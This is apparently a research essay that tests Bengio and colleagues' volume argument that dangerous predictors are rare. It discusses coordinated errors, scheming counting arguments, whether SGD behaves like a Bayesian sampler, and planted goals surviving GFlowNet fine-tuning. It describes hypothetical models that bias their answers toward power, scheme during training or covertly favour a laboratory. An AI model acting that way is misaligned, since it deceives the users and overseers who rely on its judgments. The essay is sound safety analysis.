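In his FAR.AI talk, Bengio treated agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more reliably it reaches its goals despite chance and opposition, and he measures this by how unlikely the same success would be for a system that chose at random. His example is the game of Go. Suppose that only one move in 100 is good against a reasonable opponent, and that a player has to find a good move about 100 times. The probability of winning with random moves is then

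(1/100)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰

The winning player's score is the base-2 logarithm of this number, or about 664 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of random players who would do as well.

Bengio applies the same reasoning to predictors. A predictor that biased its answers to get more power or more computers would have to bias many of them, each in the direction that served that goal. Such predictors therefore occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of all predictors, and he considers it very unlikely that training would reach one while moving toward the posterior.

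Bengio and colleagues (2026) give a larger example, in which the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Causing severe harm to 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors with a given loss would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

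The assumption that errors are independent matters because a network uses the same weights for every question, and its errors often have a common cause. Suppose one network in a thousand has learned to treat gradual influence as harmless. That network might make all 10,000 errors needed for the harm, so the share of dangerous networks would be about one in a thousand however many replies the harm required. The network need not have a goal, though a goal would link its errors in the same way. Bengio and colleagues allow for such links by counting only the effective number of independent errors. If that number is close to 1, the volume argument gives little reason to think dangerous networks are rare.

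### Rare networks that training finds anyway

By the same calculation, networks that play Go well are extremely rare, yet training produces them. It can do so because it improves a network gradually instead of drawing complete networks at random until one wins. If a learner were told after each move whether it was good, it would need about 100 attempts per move, or 10,000 for the whole game, instead of 10²⁰⁰. Real Go programs get less direct feedback, but they can still build on partial success. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares calculations of this kind to the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. That argument leaves out natural selection, which preserves partial successes.

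Accurate predictors are rare as well. If a random network has a 1% chance of being close to the posterior on each of 10,000 unrelated questions, its chance of being close on all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. If rarity alone put a network out of training's reach, nobody could train the Scientist AI. The designers also need the premise that training pushes toward accuracy but not toward coordinated errors.

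The designers rely on consequence invariance for this premise because it removes any training signal that would indicate progress toward a harmful plan. They also compare only networks with about the same loss, so the calculation depends on what share of equally accurate networks are dangerous, not on how rare accurate networks are.

The premise has to hold quite precisely, because a weak push toward coordination can add up over many updates. If each update raised the odds of coordination by 0.07%, about 660,000 updates would offset all 664 bits. Feedback between a sampler and the network that scores its theories could supply such a push without any reward for harm, if the scoring errors happened to favor the same outcome.

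### How rarity depends on the geometry of errors

An appendix to the 2026 paper divides the bound into four parts. Among networks with similar losses, the share of dangerous ones after training is at most

exp(enrichment + starting bias + number of patterns − rarity)

All four terms are logarithms. Rarity measures how unusual it is for a network's errors to form one particular harmful pattern. The number of patterns accounts for the different ways to cause the same harm. The starting bias corrects for any tendency of the initial weights to favor such patterns. Enrichment measures how much training can concentrate on dangerous networks through properties the training algorithm responds to, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss.

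The paper works out the rarity term for a simple case. A network's errors can be represented as an arrow with one coordinate for each query. The loss determines the arrow's length but not its direction. Suppose there are a million queries, of which 10,000 matter for the harm, and every direction is equally likely. On average, those 10,000 queries account for 1% of the arrow's squared length. If a network could be dangerous only when they accounted for at least 2%, the probability of a dangerous network would be at most e⁻¹⁹⁵⁷, or about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰, by the paper's formula. If they had to account for half, the limit would be about e⁻⁸⁰⁷⁰⁰⁰.

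Bengio and colleagues expect enrichment to grow with the number of independent harmful errors, and rarity to grow with the far larger number of all possible queries, so rarity should easily outweigh enrichment. This seems right if a dangerous network must concentrate half of its error on the harmful queries. But if it needs only twice the usual share there, the rarity exponent also grows with the number of harmful queries, and is 1,957 for 10,000 of them. Training could cancel that rarity by raising the odds by about 22% for each harmful query.

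Some directions may also be more likely than others. The paper warns that dangerous networks could be much more common if the loss barely penalizes the errors that make them dangerous. If training drew the 10,000 harmful queries a tenth as often as the others, each could have ten times the squared error for the same contribution to the loss. Together they would then typically account for about 9% of the total squared error instead of 1%, and most networks would exceed the 2% threshold. The design makes this less likely by requiring that training include enough safety questions.

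The starting weights may provide some protection. If an untrained network gives every statement a probability near 50%, it is unlikely to report the very low risks that would get harmful actions past a guardrail. But an accurate guardrail has to report very low risks for most ordinary actions, so training must move many of the network's risk estimates far below 50%.

### Coordination as a side effect of a useful ability

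Bengio and colleagues accept that training could indirectly favor dangerous networks if they tended to have some other property that improves the loss, such as capability or coherence. Internal planning is the obvious candidate, since it could help a network predict people and other AIs.

Suppose that one in a million networks at a given loss is dangerous, that 1% of the networks at that loss contain a planner, and that all the dangerous ones do. One planner in 10,000 is then dangerous, so if training always produced a planner, the dangerous share would rise to one in 10,000. If planners were rarer but the same fraction of them were dangerous, training would have to concentrate on a smaller set of networks, but the result would be the same. The rarity of planners among random networks therefore offers no protection once training selects for planning.

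Comparing networks with the same loss does not avoid this problem. Perhaps only networks with planners can reach the lowest losses. The share of dangerous networks at those losses would then be one in 10,000 even if training did not raise it. Researchers could not estimate this share by drawing random weights, because they would almost never draw a network with such a low loss.

The designers therefore need evidence that planners trained for prediction rarely start to choose answers by their effects. The calculation for Go does not provide this evidence, because it gives the probability that unplanned choices will happen to win. A network that already forecasts the effects of its answers has most of what it needs to choose answers by those effects.

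### Whether a network could afford a goal

In 2025, the designers gave another reason to expect goal-directed networks to be rare. They argued that an inference network never has enough computation, so using any of it for long-term planning would make some of its predictions less precise. Training would then favor a network that used all its computation for prediction.

The strength of this pressure depends on how much computation the goal needs. Suppose that doubling the available computation lowers the loss by 5%, and that a plan uses 0.1% of that computation. Removing the plan would lower the loss by only about 0.007%. Small improvements add up over many updates, so gradient descent could still remove the plan, but only if some small change to the weights both weakened the plan and freed capacity for prediction.

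A goal might also require less extra computation than the argument assumes, since it would add only a comparison between consequences that the Predictor has to forecast anyway. A network of fixed size does roughly the same amount of calculation on every query, so an easy question may leave some of its capacity unused. The network could use that capacity to check for an opportunity to pursue its goal without making its answer worse.

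The argument works best against a network that tries to make an elaborate plan from scratch while answering a hard question. It is much weaker against a standing preference that affects a few answers, and it also weakens as networks get larger.

### Counting arguments about scheming

Researchers have argued about a similar calculation for ordinary AI systems. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, an AI-safety researcher, estimated the probability that a model would perform well in training partly to gain power later for itself or other AIs. He put it at about 25% for a model with somewhat better than human abilities, trained to predict text and then to earn human approval on long, realistic tasks. His estimate assumes that the model is already goal-directed and aware of its situation, so it does not apply to the Predictor, whose training avoids those tasks and is meant to prevent such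 goals.

One argument for scheming is based on counting possible goals. Nearly any long-term goal would give a model a reason to behave well until training ends, but only a few would make it value good behavior for its own sake. Possible schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers, so training seems more likely to produce one. Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, pointing out that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks fit their training data and fail on everything else. For 100 unseen yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and most of them are wrong about half the time. Yet trained networks often do well on unseen questions, because training does not make all the possibilities equally likely.

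Defenders of counting arguments reply that engineers had to discover methods that prevent overfitting, and that nobody has yet shown which methods prevent scheming. This is a fair reason to remain uncertain, but it does not justify treating the count as an estimate of probability. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of these arguments, in which the conclusion holds only "absent any strong reason" to expect the less numerous outcome.

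Belrose and Pope criticize the argument that scheming is likely because many different goals would lead a system to scheme. Bengio's count supports the opposite conclusion, because almost none of the possible patterns of answers serve any goal. The two counts are compatible, since the argument for scheming starts from a capable system that already has some goal, while Bengio starts from all possible predictors. But either count gives a probability only if training selects networks roughly in proportion to it. Someone who rejects the count of goals because training strongly favors some networks over others should ask for evidence that training meets this condition before accepting the count of patterns.

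### Which networks gradient descent favors

Experiments can test how closely gradient descent follows volume. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) should in theory follow it closely. As *MCMC* (2025) explains, stochastic gradient descent looks for a single set of weights with a low loss, whereas SGLD adds random noise to each update so that it samples many sets of weights from a posterior. This posterior is over the network's weights, not over theories about the world. Low-loss regions with a larger volume get more of its probability.

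Ordinary gradient descent also contains noise, because each update uses only a small batch of data. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), gradient descent would behave like Langevin sampling if this noise were constant and equally strong in every direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how, with a constant step size, the weights move toward an optimum and then bounce around near it. This resembles sampling within one region, but it doesn't show that the probability of training reaching each of several distant regions is proportional to that region's volume.

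*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimates how often training to zero error ends at each function, and how probable that function is among random networks that also have zero training error. Across a series of standard networks and datasets, the two probabilities correlated well, and the same small fraction of functions dominated both. The paper concludes that gradient descent behaves to a first approximation like a Bayesian sampler with an exponential bias toward simple functions, although smaller differences remain.

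This is some of the best evidence for the designers' view that training adds little preference of its own. But it comes from common functions, and the designers are concerned with very rare ones. Suppose training raised the probability of a dangerous function from one in a trillion to one in a million. An experiment with 10,000 training runs would probably never reach that function and so would miss the millionfold increase.

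The bias toward simple functions also weakens the volume argument. Describing a network that made 10,000 unrelated errors would take many bits, but one that followed the rule "understate the risk of anything that helps laboratory A" might need only 100 bits more than an honest network. If a function's share of random weights halves with each extra bit, the rule-following network would be about 10³⁰ times rarer than the honest one. That is still very rare, but far less rare than a factor of 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would imply. The evidence that gradient descent follows volume therefore supports a small enrichment factor, but it also gives a reason to expect coordinated errors to take up more volume than Bengio's calculation suggests.

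### Starting from an existing language model

These estimates of rarity all concern random starting weights, but the designers' short-term guardrail would start from an existing frontier model. That model could realistically have a harmful disposition already, since Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence of deceptive and self-preserving behavior in current systems.

The bound on dangerous Predictors does not carry over easily to training that starts from one particular model, because the dangerous share at the start is then either zero or one. The theorem also requires that training never reach a set of networks that had zero probability at the start, and this fails as soon as the model's weights change. One could treat the earlier training as part of the random process and consider many models made in the same way. But if 5% of those models were dangerous, the bound could not be lower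 than 5%, even if posterior training added no enrichment.

Researchers have already trained language models with GFlowNet losses. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) treats a model's written reasoning as a hidden explanation that connects a question to its answer. The score can be the probability that the original model writes a piece of reasoning, multiplied by the probability that it then gives the right answer. Suppose the model writes one argument with probability 0.02 and then gives the right answer 90% of the time, and writes another with probability 0.06 but then gives the right answer only 10% of the time. The scores are 0.018 and 0.006. If these are the only two arguments, an exact sampler will write the first 75% of the time, although the original model was three times as likely to write the second.

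With 10 labeled examples, the method trained a 6-billion-parameter language model to judge whether sentences were subjective, and the model's accuracy was 10.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, it outperformed both supervised fine-tuning and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, by 63%. The sampler also wrote varied chains of reasoning, which helped when the researchers combined answers from several chains.

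These results show that GFlowNet training can improve an existing model's reasoning with small amounts of data, but not whether the fine-tuned model keeps goals that the original had. A score based on the original model's probabilities could preserve those goals. Suppose 10% of the original model's successful arguments include a remark meant to win the reader's trust. An exact sampler would have zero loss and would also include such remarks in 10% of its arguments, so more accurate sampling would reproduce the habit more closely.

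Later methods, including FlowRL and Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (both 2025), use related losses to fine-tune language models on rewards. If the score multiplies the original model's probability by a factor that depends only on the reward, two answers with the same reward keep their original relative odds, so the loss does not penalize a preference between them. A guardrail would avoid this problem if its scores came from a prior and likelihoods that did not depend on the original model. But it might still keep a goal that affected only answers its new training rarely scored.

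### An experiment on rarity and inherited goals

Researchers could test the volume argument in a small world where they can calculate the posterior exactly. They would train several thousand networks starting from different random weights, and use SGLD to draw others with the same range of losses. They would then check whether each network's errors on a chosen set of queries all favored the same outcome, and repeat the check with larger sets of queries.

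How the share of coordinated networks falls would show whether their errors were independent. In the table, each error has a 10% chance of favoring the outcome. In the last column, 1% of the networks also have a common cause that makes every error favor it.

| Errors that must favor the same outcome | Share of networks if errors are independent | Share if 1% have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
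| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If the share kept falling by the same factor, Bengio's calculation would be a reasonable guide to harms that require many errors. If it levelled off, larger harms would not be much rarer than small ones. To check whether the common cause was a goal, researchers would then reverse how readers respond to the answers. A higher share among the trained networks than among those drawn by SGLD would suggest that training favored coordination, although SGLD may also miss some networks with a given loss.

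Bengio and colleagues propose a related search for dangerous networks within narrow ranges of loss. They also suggest testing whether gradients, curvature or the state of the training algorithm can predict which networks are dangerous. If they can, training has information it could use to concentrate on those networks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can refute a claim that dangerous networks are rare but cannot prove it. If a sample of 3,000 networks included no dangerous ones, the true share could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

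For the short-term plan, researchers should repeat the experiment with pretrained language models. They could train some to favor a particular laboratory, leave others alone, and then fine-tune both groups with the same posterior loss. Half of each group should use exact scores and half should use the model's own scores. The researchers would compare the groups at equal loss on questions left out of the fine-tuning, and reverse the laboratory's funding rule to see whether any bias changed direction. If the planted preference survived with exact scores, a low posterior loss would not be enough to make an existing model safe as a guardrail. If it survived only when the model supplied its own scores, the designers could keep the short-term plan but would need an independent way to score explanations.
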